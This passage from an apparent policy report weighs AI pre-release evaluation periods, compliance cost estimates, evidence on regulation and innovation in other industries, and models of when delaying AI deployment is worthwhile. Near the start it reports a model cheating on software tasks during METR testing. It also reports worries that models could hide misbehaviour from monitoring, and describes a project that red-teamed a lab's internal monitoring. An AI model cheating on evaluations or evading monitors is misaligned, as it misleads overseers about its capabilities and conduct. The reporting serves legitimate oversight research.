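Extending the evaluation period from one week to 20 business days would add three weeks to a release if no other work overlapped. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this could disrupt release schedules and would tie up the developer's staff. The developer may also keep changing the model during those weeks, so evaluators could test a different version from the one the public gets.

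Charnock and colleagues think better access could make up for some of the missing time. For example, an evaluator who can see how likely a model considered each possible next word learns more from each answer than one who sees only the words, and so needs fewer answers. Better access also raises the risk that company secrets leak, but Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can manage this risk with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms.

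More testing time before a release would not solve every problem. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated on so many software tasks that the result depended on how METR counted the cheating. One method gave an estimate that the model could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours, while another gave more than 270 hours. METR also worries that future models will learn to hide misbehaviour from the company's monitoring, and says that checking for this "requires deep access to internal systems".

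That kind of checking doesn't have to happen just before a release. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring in a project that METR published in October 2026. Such work takes up engineers' time and exposes the company's secrets, but it doesn't have to delay a release. METR has argued since January 2025 that testing before release is inadequate as the main way to manage risk, because a model can already be dangerous while only the company's staff are using it. That argument favours giving evaluators ongoing access, as Amodei has proposed, over making the final test longer.

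### What the laws would cost

Estimates of the cost of complying with a law range from thousands of dollars per product to hundreds of billions for a country. They differ mostly because they are based on different assumptions about how many companies the law covers and how much of the required work those companies already do.

Estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act depend partly on how much of the required work companies would do without it. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk AI system worth €170,000, or about 4 percent. Verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500. But a study the Commission had ordered put the full cost of the required work at about €29,000, or 17 percent. The Commission's figure was lower because it assumed companies would do much of this work anyway.

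In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, published by the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Mueller (2021) started from the higher figure and estimated that the act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. He also warned that a firm with €10 million in annual sales could pay up to €400,000 to put one high-risk system on the market, mostly to set up quality control.

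Laurer, Renda and Yeung (2021), who included contributors to the Commission's study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* that the 17 percent figure applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that did none of the required work already. This is a strong objection to the €31 billion estimate but a weaker one to the warning about small firms, because young companies are the most likely to have no quality control yet. Neither side's figures apply to frontier developers, because the Commission's 2021 proposal had no duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added those later.

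City Journal, a magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, puts the cost of "existing AI regulation" in the United States at $4 billion to $177 billion. The range comes from *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). Both figures are ten-year costs of rules under California's consumer privacy law, but they describe different things.

The $4 billion figure is for a rule that makes businesses assess the privacy risks of handling personal data, and it is based on the state's estimates of hours and wages. The $177 billion figure is for a rule that lets consumers opt out of automated decisions about things like loans and jobs. To calculate it, Rinehart asked the chatbot Grok to play a compliance officer and guess how many hours the work would take. The rules apply to up to 52,326 businesses, nearly all of which use software rather than develop frontier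 models.

He tried chatbots because official estimates are poor, and he has a point. A government watchdog's review of federal paperwork estimates found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. But no one has checked the chatbots' answers against a real company's records, and those answers differed. For the first year of risk assessments, ChatGPT gave 90 to 250 hours, while Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580, compared with the state's figure of 120. *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, a later article from Rinehart's think tank, AEI, used chatbot estimates for another bill and reached a total anywhere from billions to "low trillions" of dollars.

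Rinehart's totals also look about nine times too high for his own inputs. His highest chatbot estimate for the risk assessments is 580 hours in the first year and 240 hours in each later year. At the official wage of $56.40 an hour, the assessments would cost the 52,326 businesses covered $1.7 billion in the first year and $0.7 billion in each of the next nine. That adds up to about $8.1 billion over the ten years, but Rinehart gives $74.1 billion.

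The ratio between those totals, 9.16, converts a fixed yearly cost into its present value over ten years at the 2 percent discount rate he used. He seems to have applied it to a sum that already covered ten years. The same ratio fits his figures based on the state's estimates. Without that step, a range of $4 billion to $177 billion becomes roughly $0.5 billion to $19 billion. The top of the corrected range is about $37,000 a year for each business.

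The trade group CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that the federal government would gain $600 billion by 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. The figure concerns the federal budget, so it doesn't measure what any developer pays.

The larger part, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue. CCIA took a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American output by 1.5 percent by 2035. CCIA then calculated the tax on that growth and credited all of it to preemption. This would be right only if AI added nothing to the economy for ten years if the states kept their laws. Penn Wharton made its forecast while those laws were in force and more were on the way. If state laws reduced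 the growth from AI by a tenth, removing them would add about $56 billion in tax revenue.

The remaining $39 billion is savings on federal contracts. CCIA assumed that preemption would increase the use of AI among contractors by 20 percent, multiplied this by a 15 percent productivity gain for workers who use AI, and applied the resulting 3 percent to $1.3 trillion in spending. The 20 percent is a guess. In another version of the estimate, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, put the total at up to $269 billion, less than half as much.

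State laws could still slow adoption. CCIA gives a plausible example of a firm whose offices in California and Texas can't share an AI tool because the two states' rules conflict. But CCIA's figure depends almost entirely on assuming the effect it is supposed to measure.

### Large developers and small firms

For a frontier developer, paperwork costs little compared with training. A rule proposed under Biden's 2023 executive order would have required developers of the most advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours each. Rinehart notes that CCIA and the US Chamber of Commerce both called that estimate far too low. The highest figure he cites is $815,500 a year per company, from the head of a cryptocurrency payments firm.

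California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so that sum is a reasonable minimum training cost for a frontier model. The $815,500 is 0.8 percent of it. At about $100 an hour, the rate for lawyers in California's estimates, the official 333 hours would cost about $33,500, or 0.03 percent. City Journal cites a chatbot's estimate of 1,140 hours for the same rule and later describes such regulations as "applying to tens of thousands of companies", but this rule would not have applied to that many.

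These figures cover reporting only. Annual audits, stronger security and staff to deal with evaluators would cost more. If a company hired 20 people for this work at $300,000 each, the $6 million bill would equal 6 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run, but only 0.6 percent of annual training spending at a company that spends $1 billion a year on training.

Delaying a release can cost a large developer much more than paperwork does. If a new model would bring in an extra $100 million a month, a 30-day delay postpones about $100 million in revenue, more than 100 times the highest estimate of the cost of reporting. The company may recover part of that if the model stays on sale for longer. A frontier company's objection to the cost of a law is therefore more convincing against a waiting period than against a duty to publish documents.

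Compliance costs small firms a larger share of their revenue because much of the cost is fixed. A business covered by both of the California privacy rules would pay up to about $39,600 in the first year at the official rates. That is 4 percent of revenue for a firm with sales of $1 million, and 0.004 percent for one with sales of $1 billion.

HKS Student Policy Review's *Why compliance costs of AI commercialization maybe holding start-ups back* models a tripling of fixed compliance costs. A start-up's operating margin falls from 13 percent to minus 7 percent, while a technology giant's barely changes. The start-up's 20-point drop means compliance must already have taken 10 percent of its revenue, which is a heavy burden. A firm that initially spent 1 percent of its revenue on compliance would lose only 2 points.

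Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) likewise argues that state laws meant to restrain large companies may protect them from competition, because these companies have legal teams that can handle several states and can pay for custom bias audits. The audits come from laws on how businesses use AI to make decisions. Colorado's original AI Act is also a law of this kind, and Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a loss of 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output from it. Such laws apply to thousands of ordinary firms, whereas most frontier safety bills have size thresholds that exclude them.

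A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would fall below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 computing operations and pay nothing to comply, however high the fixed cost. Safety measures could still affect it indirectly if a test delays the model it is waiting for, or if the developer charges more to cover the cost of safeguards.

A threshold also has drawbacks. It measures computing or money rather than danger, which was Newsom's complaint about Senate Bill 1047. A company just below the line has a reason to stay there, because crossing it brings all the duties at once. A threshold based on computing can also catch a young company that has raised enough to train a huge model but has hardly any sales. California's Senate Bill 53 reduces that problem by keeping its heaviest duties for the largest developers. As chips improve, a fixed number of operations gets cheaper to reach,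 so a law that covers a handful of companies today will cover more later unless someone raises the threshold.

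## Have safety rules slowed innovation in other industries?

Some rules have slowed innovation in other industries, most clearly the American drug law of 1962. But several of the largest estimates also include the effects of other events from about the same time, and a few rules seem to have helped an industry grow. Two well-studied examples, a French labour law and a European privacy law, are not safety measures, but they are relevant to the belief that safety measures delay AI progress because they show how companies respond to new legal duties. Researchers usually measure innovation by counting patents, new products or investments, none of which is the same as AI progress.

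### French firms that stay small

A French company that reaches 50 employees must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, set up a health and safety committee, and appoint a union representative. A company with 49 employees has none of these duties, so researchers can compare firms of almost the same size.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen's *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* followed 182,347 French firms that started with 10 to 100 employees, between 1994 and 2007. French firms take on extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees. Larger firms were generally more likely to have a patent, but the share with a patent dropped among firms just below 50 employees, and it rose more slowly with size above that threshold than below it. British and American firms, which face no such jump in duties at 50, don't show that change.

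Firms just below the threshold might be less inventive for some other reason, so Aghion and his coauthors ran a second test on 20,640 manufacturers that export. When foreign demand for a firm's products grew, the firm usually patented more a couple of years later. Firms with 45 to 49 employees increased their patenting much less. They seem to have passed up a chance to grow because growing would have made them subject to the duties.

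Aghion and colleagues estimate that the duties act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce innovation across the French economy by 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. For exporting manufacturers, which innovate more than other firms, they estimate a 15.2 percent reduction in innovation. These estimates are less certain than the dip below 50 employees because they depend on a model of how firms invest and grow.

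Nearly all of the lost innovation was minor. The researchers sorted patents by how often later patents cited them and found the effect only among the less cited ones, with no significant change in the top 10 percent. The new duties are hardly worth taking on for a small improvement that takes a firm from 49 employees to 51, but they are for an invention that takes it to 200. Even so, VoxEU's *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations* argues that the usual estimates of regulatory costs are too low because they ignore innovation.

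Other research on labour law has had mixed results. Aghion and colleagues cite a comparison of multinational companies in which strong job protection reduced radical innovation but did not affect minor innovation, the reverse of their own result. They also cite evidence that making dismissal harder increased innovation, perhaps because employees put more effort into new ideas when their employer can't threaten to fire them. Those researchers compared countries or American states, which differ in many ways besides their labour laws, so the French evidence is more convincing about cause and effect.

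### Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It restricts how companies use personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They report that about a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps then fell by 47 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, so many of the missing apps would have found users. The researchers calculate that the shortage of new apps would eventually reduce the benefit users get from the store by about a third.

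The study compares the Play Store before and after the GDPR. The law covers any company that handles the data of EU residents, wherever the company is based, so it was hard to find unaffected apps for comparison. Anything else that happened to the Play Store in 2018 could therefore look like an effect of the GDPR.

According to a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time. Its store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store shrank by about a tenth after the GDPR took effect, much as it had been shrinking before.

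The Oxford critics are probably right that Google's purge explains much of the disappearance of existing apps. Their case is weaker for new apps, because by late 2018 the number of new apps per quarter had fallen by half on Apple's store too, which Google's policies can't explain. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The GDPR probably did reduce the supply of new apps, but nobody can say by exactly how much. The decline began before the law took effect, either because developers anticipated the law or because the app market was already slowing.

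Research on investment has a better comparison group. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared European technology ventures with American ones in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, using deals from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of European deals fell by 26.1 percent relative to the American number, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 31 percent for ventures that rely heavily on data and 34 percent for early-stage deals. The GDPR regulates data, so the larger fall among data-reliant ventures is a good reason to think the law caused at least part of the decline.

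The comparison could still exaggerate Europe's loss, because some investors may have moved their money to the United States. If each side had 100 deals a month and 15 of Europe's moved to the United States, Europe would have 85 and the United States 115. The ratio of European to American deals would fall by 26 percent, though Europe lost only 15 percent of its deals. Jia, Jin and Wagman got similar results when they compared Europe with the rest of the world, where less of the money is likely to have gone, so such moves probably explain only part of the fall.

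Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, examined 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019 to see which investors had pulled back. European deals led by American investors fell by 21 percent relative to American deals, or about $1.6 billion a year in investment, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025). Deals by European investors showed no statistically significant fall. The American decline eased over time, and more Americans began investing alongside European partners who knew the local rules. Some of the initial decline therefore seems to have come from temporary unfamiliarity with the law. The Data Catalyst Institute supported two of the researchers for this work.

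Furman's claim about Europe's AI rules rests on evidence of this kind. That evidence supports only the narrower claim that a broad data law made investors more cautious about young European companies for at least a year. The researchers counted only deals, though fewer deals can mean fewer inventions later.

### New drugs after 1962

The drug law is the closest of these examples to a licence for AI models. Since 1938, American companies had needed to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but they could sell it if the agency didn't object by a deadline. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments also gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people and removed the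 agency's deadline.

Far fewer new drugs were introduced after the 1962 amendments. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted an average of 41.5 drugs a year with a new chemical formula between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. To estimate how many there would have been without the amendments, he built a statistical model of drug introductions from 1948 to 1962, using the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the whole fall to the amendments. He estimated that their net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drugs.

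In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected that Peltzman had attributed everything his model failed to explain to the law. They listed other possible causes. Drug companies might have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Better science had made safety tests more thorough and expensive, and companies might have run those tests even if nobody had required them. Thalidomide could have made companies and doctors wary of new drugs. The economist Stanley Lebergott, whom they cite, thought the number of adventurous drugs would have fallen even if the FDA had done nothing.

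They also found that the evidence didn't support the FDA's defence that the law had mostly kept out drugs of little value. Most expert lists of important new drugs also showed a decline, and expert panels had judged fewer than 10 percent of new drugs ineffective both before and after 1962.

Grabowski and colleagues proposed using Britain as a comparison, because its drug companies were similar to America's but its regulation was very different. Peltzman had already made a rough version of this comparison. In 1960 and 1961, 113 new drugs reached the American market for every 100 that reached the British one. Between 1966 and 1971 the figure fell to 52, a drop of 54 percent. He estimated from his model that the law cut American introductions by 66 percent in those later years. Causes that both countries shared, such as a shortage of easy discoveries, could explain the difference between the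 two percentages, but most of the fall in American introductions was particular to the United States.

The British figures also count against Lebergott's explanation. Thalidomide had been on sale in Britain, whereas the FDA had kept it off the American market under the old law. If fear of another disaster were the main cause, new drugs should have fallen more in Britain than in the United States. The amendments therefore probably slowed the arrival of new drugs substantially, even if Peltzman overstated their share of the decline.

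His paper doesn't show whether the rules were worth it, because it doesn't cover their effect on drug safety. A faster flow of drugs might have included another thalidomide. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later paper on the costs of FDA regulation, finds that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 brought very large net benefits, so a slow review can clearly be harmful when the product is good. It also finds that making it easier to sell generic drugs, which are cheap copies of existing medicines, lowered prices but discouraged the development of new ones, so removing a regulatory barrier doesn't always speed up innovation.

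### Rules that helped

In 1995 Michael Porter of Harvard Business School and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can prompt companies to innovate. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis, and it has two main forms. The weak form is that a rule leads companies to invent things they would not otherwise have invented, such as a cleaner engine. The strong form is that those inventions save or earn a company more than it spends complying with the rule.

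The weak form has much better support. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that American industries spent more on research after their costs of complying with pollution rules rose, but found little sign of extra patents. Stefan Ambec and three colleagues reviewed the evidence in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2013) and concluded that it supported the weak form fairly well and was mixed on the strong one. Companies already have a motive to look for profitable inventions, so it would be surprising if rules regularly led them to profits they had missed.

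The weak form is compatible with the belief that safety measures delay AI progress. A company has a limited number of engineers, and those who work on a cleaner engine aren't working on a more powerful one. A safety rule could likewise increase research on controlling AI models while slowing the growth of their capabilities. Carvão wants regulation partly because it could increase research on control.

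The design of a rule affects what people invent. David Popp studied patents for scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke of coal power stations. Before 1990, American rules effectively required new coal power stations to install scrubbers. Inventors made them cheaper to run, but no better at removing the gas, because a power station gained nothing from exceeding the requirement. After Congress created tradable pollution permits in 1990, removing more gas saved money, and newer scrubbers removed more. Similarly, an AI safety rule that specifies a particular test may lead companies to find cheaper ways to pass it, while a rule that rewards lower risk gives them a reason to reduce risk.

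A safety rule can also help an industry by making customers trust its products. Early American aviation is a plausible case. Aircraft makers and airlines asked for federal regulation because they thought people would not fly in large numbers until flying was safer. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the government responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and setting traffic rules. These rules didn't stop the industry from growing quickly. Airline passengers rose from about 6,000 in 1926 to more than 150,000 in 1929. The act doesn't account for all of this growth, since Charles Lindbergh's solo flight across the Atlantic in 1927 made flying fashionable and government airmail contracts supported the airlines.

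Drug regulation may have had a similar benefit. Peltzman noted that independent checks could in theory raise demand for new drugs, because doctors have little reason to trust a seller's own claims, although his data didn't show it. Greene and Podolsky (2012) write that the 1962 law laid the groundwork for the phased clinical trials that researchers have since used to learn which treatments work. Counting new drugs doesn't measure that benefit. The effect of new rules may also depend on how much regulation already exists. *The Impact of US Medical Product Regulatory Complexity on Innovation* (2022), a preliminary study by an employee of the drug company Takeda, reports that innovation in American medical products first accelerated as rules grew more complex, but that this trend later reversed.

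### When an accident slows an industry

Supporters of safety measures argue that an accident can delay an industry more than the precautions would have. Carvão writes that an AI catastrophe would cause a backlash that could stop people from enjoying the technology's benefits, but he offers no measurements to support this. Nuclear power and driverless taxis give some idea of how large such a backlash can be, though both industries also had other problems.

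On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. It also imposed new requirements that forced builders to change reactors already under construction. The plant's other reactor was undamaged but stayed shut until October 1985.

American reactor building had begun to decline before the accident. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and they placed no more orders for decades. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast, and high interest rates made long projects expensive. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that construction costs, excluding inflation and interest, roughly tripled among reactors begun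 between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident.

Reactors still under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 ended up costing far more than those already finished. The accident does not explain the whole difference, because builders had started most of these reactors later, when costs were already higher, and troubled projects were more likely to be unfinished when it happened. The accident probably made the industry's existing problems worse and ruled out a quick recovery. Tighter safety rules were also one reason costs rose before 1979, so opponents of regulation can cite the same history.

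On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

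Cruise had already cost General Motors about $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, before the accident. GM later gave up the business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. The accident also took away the revenue and public trust that might have justified more spending. Some of the damage came from how Cruise behaved afterwards. California's regulators accused it of withholding footage of the dragging, and Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators.

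The accident did not stop the robotaxi industry. Waymo, a rival owned by Google's parent company, kept its permits in San Francisco and later expanded there and in other cities. After Three Mile Island, the regulator held up reactors belonging to utilities that had done nothing wrong, because their designs might have had the same weaknesses. How much time an industry loses after an accident depends partly on whether officials and the public blame one company or the technology. The AI pauses of summer 2026 were closer to the Cruise case, because OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work after their own models misbehaved. A disaster that many people thought any frontier model could cause might also delay companies that were not at fault, as Three Mile Island did.

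### What carries over to AI

The studies of French firms and the GDPR cover thousands of mostly small businesses, and a fixed cost can determine whether a small business grows or launches a product at all. These studies are more relevant to broad laws on how businesses use AI, such as Colorado's original act, than to rules for frontier developers, which can easily afford the paperwork. The effect of a rule on frontier developers is also hard to measure, because there are so few of them that one bad decision or one breakthrough could change the average more than the rule does.

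The French evidence confirms that companies hold back just below a threshold. A law that targets the largest AI models, such as the FRONTIER Act, could have the same effect on a company approaching its computing threshold. But the leading developers aim well beyond that threshold, and they often increase computing by large steps from one model to the next. They resemble the French firms whose inventions were big enough to make the duties worthwhile. Companies a step behind are the most likely to hold back, and if they do, the leaders will face less competition.

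**Fast product cycles.** Delay does more harm when a product has a short life. A 30-day wait uses up less than 1 percent of the 12 years that a company might sell a drug before copies arrive, but about 17 percent of the six months that a developer might offer its best model before replacing it. A review as slow as the one Congress created for drugs would be ruinous for such a model. But the 1962 law removed the FDA's deadline, whereas Gottheimer's bill sets one. Peltzman's result is therefore a strong argument against an open-ended licence for AI models and a much weaker one against a short review with a fixed end.

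**Harms that fall on outsiders.** Airline passengers wanted safe aircraft for their own sake, so certification made them more willing to buy tickets. A business that buys access to an AI model gains little from safeguards that stop someone else from using the model to build a weapon. Rules against such harms are therefore unlikely to create a market as aviation rules may have done, although rules that make models more reliable could. For the same reason, customers put less pressure on developers to prevent these harms when no rule requires it. People who live near a reactor or cross the road in front of a robotaxi did not choose the product, so they have little reason to defend it after an accident.

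## When is it rational to skip a safety measure to save time?

Skipping a safety measure makes sense when the delay would cost more than the harm the measure is likely to prevent. Suppose that a measure delays benefits worth B a year by d years, and cuts the probability of a loss L by Δp. Someone who wants the best result on average should adopt it when:

Δp × L > d × B

A 30-day test delays the benefits of an AI system by 0.082 years. If the loss it guards against would equal 50 years of benefits, the test is worth the wait when it lowers the probability of that loss by more than about 0.16 percentage points, or 1 in 600. If the loss would equal one year of benefits, the test has to lower the probability by more than about 8 percentage points. An official who fears a catastrophe and one who fears an expensive hack can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a test, even if they agree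 on how long it takes and how much it lowers the probability.

Opponents of a delay can easily overestimate B. It includes only the benefits that have to wait for the test, and customers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If the old model is worth 100 a year to its users and the new one 110, they lose about 0.8 in a 30-day delay, which is 30 days' worth of the extra 10. Counting the new model's full value would give about 9.

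Supporters of testing can overestimate Δp. Suppose that 1 in 100 new models would cause a disaster, that testers would catch half of the dangerous ones, and that the developer would fix every model they caught. The test then cuts the probability of disaster by 0.5 percentage points. That is three times the reduction needed to justify the test if the loss equals 50 years of benefits, but only a sixteenth of the reduction needed if the loss equals one year. If the developer ignores the testers, the test doesn't reduce the probability of disaster at all.

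A longer delay has to remove more risk to be worthwhile. If the potential loss is 50 years of benefits, the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants would have to cut the risk by 2 to 4 percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk at 1 percent should reject that delay even if it made AI perfectly safe. Someone who puts it at 20 percent should accept the delay if it removed more than a fifth of the risk.

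### How long is it worth waiting for safer AI?

The strongest reason to hurry is that AI might save people who would otherwise die while waiting for it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness and calculates how much risk people alive today should accept.

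He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would stop ageing and extend this to 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never to build it, launching it raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If it extended people's remaining life to only 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

An average doesn't show how years of life are distributed among people. By the same arithmetic, it would be worth launching a system certain to kill 97 of every 100 people, because the other three would live long enough to raise the average. Some of Bostrom's later calculations count an extra year as worth less to someone who already has many, which makes the results more cautious.

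In practice the choice is usually about when to launch a system, so he also calculates how long it is best to wait. In this model, safety research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while 2.5 percent of people die in each year of waiting. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But the 2.5 percent who die during that year would have had an 80 percent chance of surviving an immediate launch, so waiting also lowers the average person's chance of survival by about 2 points. The two effects almost cancel out, and the best wait is only eight months.

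The general formula for the best wait, in years, is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk at the start and r is the rate at which it falls. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch (1/40) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). If the formula gives zero or less, it is best to launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
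|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Many of these waits are much longer than any safety test in use today. On the same assumptions, a 30-day test before launching a superintelligence would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points. So someone who wants AI quickly for its medical benefits still has good reason to accept a short test that works.

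The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. It assumes that everyone has the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, and so has 40 more years to live on average. But 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of the world's population. The harm of a delay of a few months depends on this actual death rate, so it is about a third of what the model implies. And delaying an AI system by a month would delay a cure by a month only if nothing else was holding the cure up.

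Bostrom thinks safety research would advance fastest just after a superintelligent system was built, because researchers could then study the system itself. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly, then pausing for a few months to a few years before full deployment. This supports testing finished models more than slowing the research that leads to them.

He also models the case where nobody knows how dangerous the system is and tests give imperfect evidence. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. On average, this gives a better result than choosing without the tests, even though they can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

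A pause can also fail to reduce the risk. Bostrom warns that work might move to less careful developers, or that chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI would advance suddenly afterwards. Either effect would make Δp smaller in the break-even calculation, and could make it negative.

### Why careful people disagree

Bostrom's calculation covers only the interests of people alive today. Extinction would also prevent everyone who might live later, so someone who counts future generations will put a far higher value on L. If the aim is for humanity to survive, the risk of waiting a year is that something other than AI destroys humanity during that year. That risk is probably much lower than the yearly death rate. Binder (2021) found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that a risk of a few percent could still be a rational gamble for humanity. But selfish people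 who want to survive should accept even more risk.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and thinks the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65, so not everyone who is concerned for their own life favours speed. A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote it as a general argument for acceleration, although the paper sets aside most moral and practical problems. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy.

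In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones first weighs higher incomes from AI against the risk of extinction. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about six times a person's annual consumption. Running the AI for another year therefore brings an expected loss of 6 percent of a year's consumption (1 percent of six years' worth) and a gain of 10 percent, so it is worth the risk. If the chance of extinction is 2 percent, the expected loss rises to 12 percent and it is best to stop at once.

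As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How long society should keep running the AI depends on how fast this happens. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, society should run it for 40 years, with incomes growing 55-fold and a one in three chance of extinction. If satisfaction levels off towards a ceiling, society might stop after 4.5 years, with incomes 57 percent higher and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

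In a second model, society faces the danger only once, when it adopts the AI. Jones calculates the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| How satisfaction rises with income | 10% yearly growth | Infinite income at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same for every doubling | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Levels off | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Levels off faster | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

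If satisfaction levels off as people get richer, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because people may give up far more safety for a longer life than for money. For both Jones and Bostrom, the case for accepting a high risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI would reduce deaths from disease and ageing.

Jones describes his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent as "completely made up", so his results are useful mainly for showing which assumptions matter. He also leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) adds pauses to Jones's model. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, and in the corrected version a pause is the best choice in some cases.

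In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue that waiting also lets society learn about the danger before it is too late to turn back. According to Jones's summary, they find that delaying a technology with large costs and benefits can be best if the costs are partly irreversible.

Suppose a technology has a 90 percent chance of being safe and bringing benefits of 1 a year for 50 years, and a 10 percent chance of being dangerous and causing a permanent loss of 200. A year of study would reveal which. Adopting the technology now is worth 25 on average (90 percent of 50, minus 10 percent of 200), while waiting a year is worth 44.1 (90 percent of 49). But if society could withdraw a dangerous technology after losing only 1, adopting it now would be worth 44.9, slightly more than waiting.

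A company can switch off a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it can't take back a model's weights once they have been published or stolen. The argument for waiting is therefore stronger when a company plans to release weights than when it plans to release a product that runs on its own computers.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the possible damage grows along with the technology's productivity, a faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption, because society has more to lose. Companies that don't pay for all the damage they cause will adopt it too quickly.

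### How a race changes the calculation

A company in a race may gain from skipping a safety measure even if doing so slows progress on average. Suppose two companies race for five rounds. The careful company moves one step per round, while the careless one moves 1.5 steps but might be ruined in any round and left with nothing.

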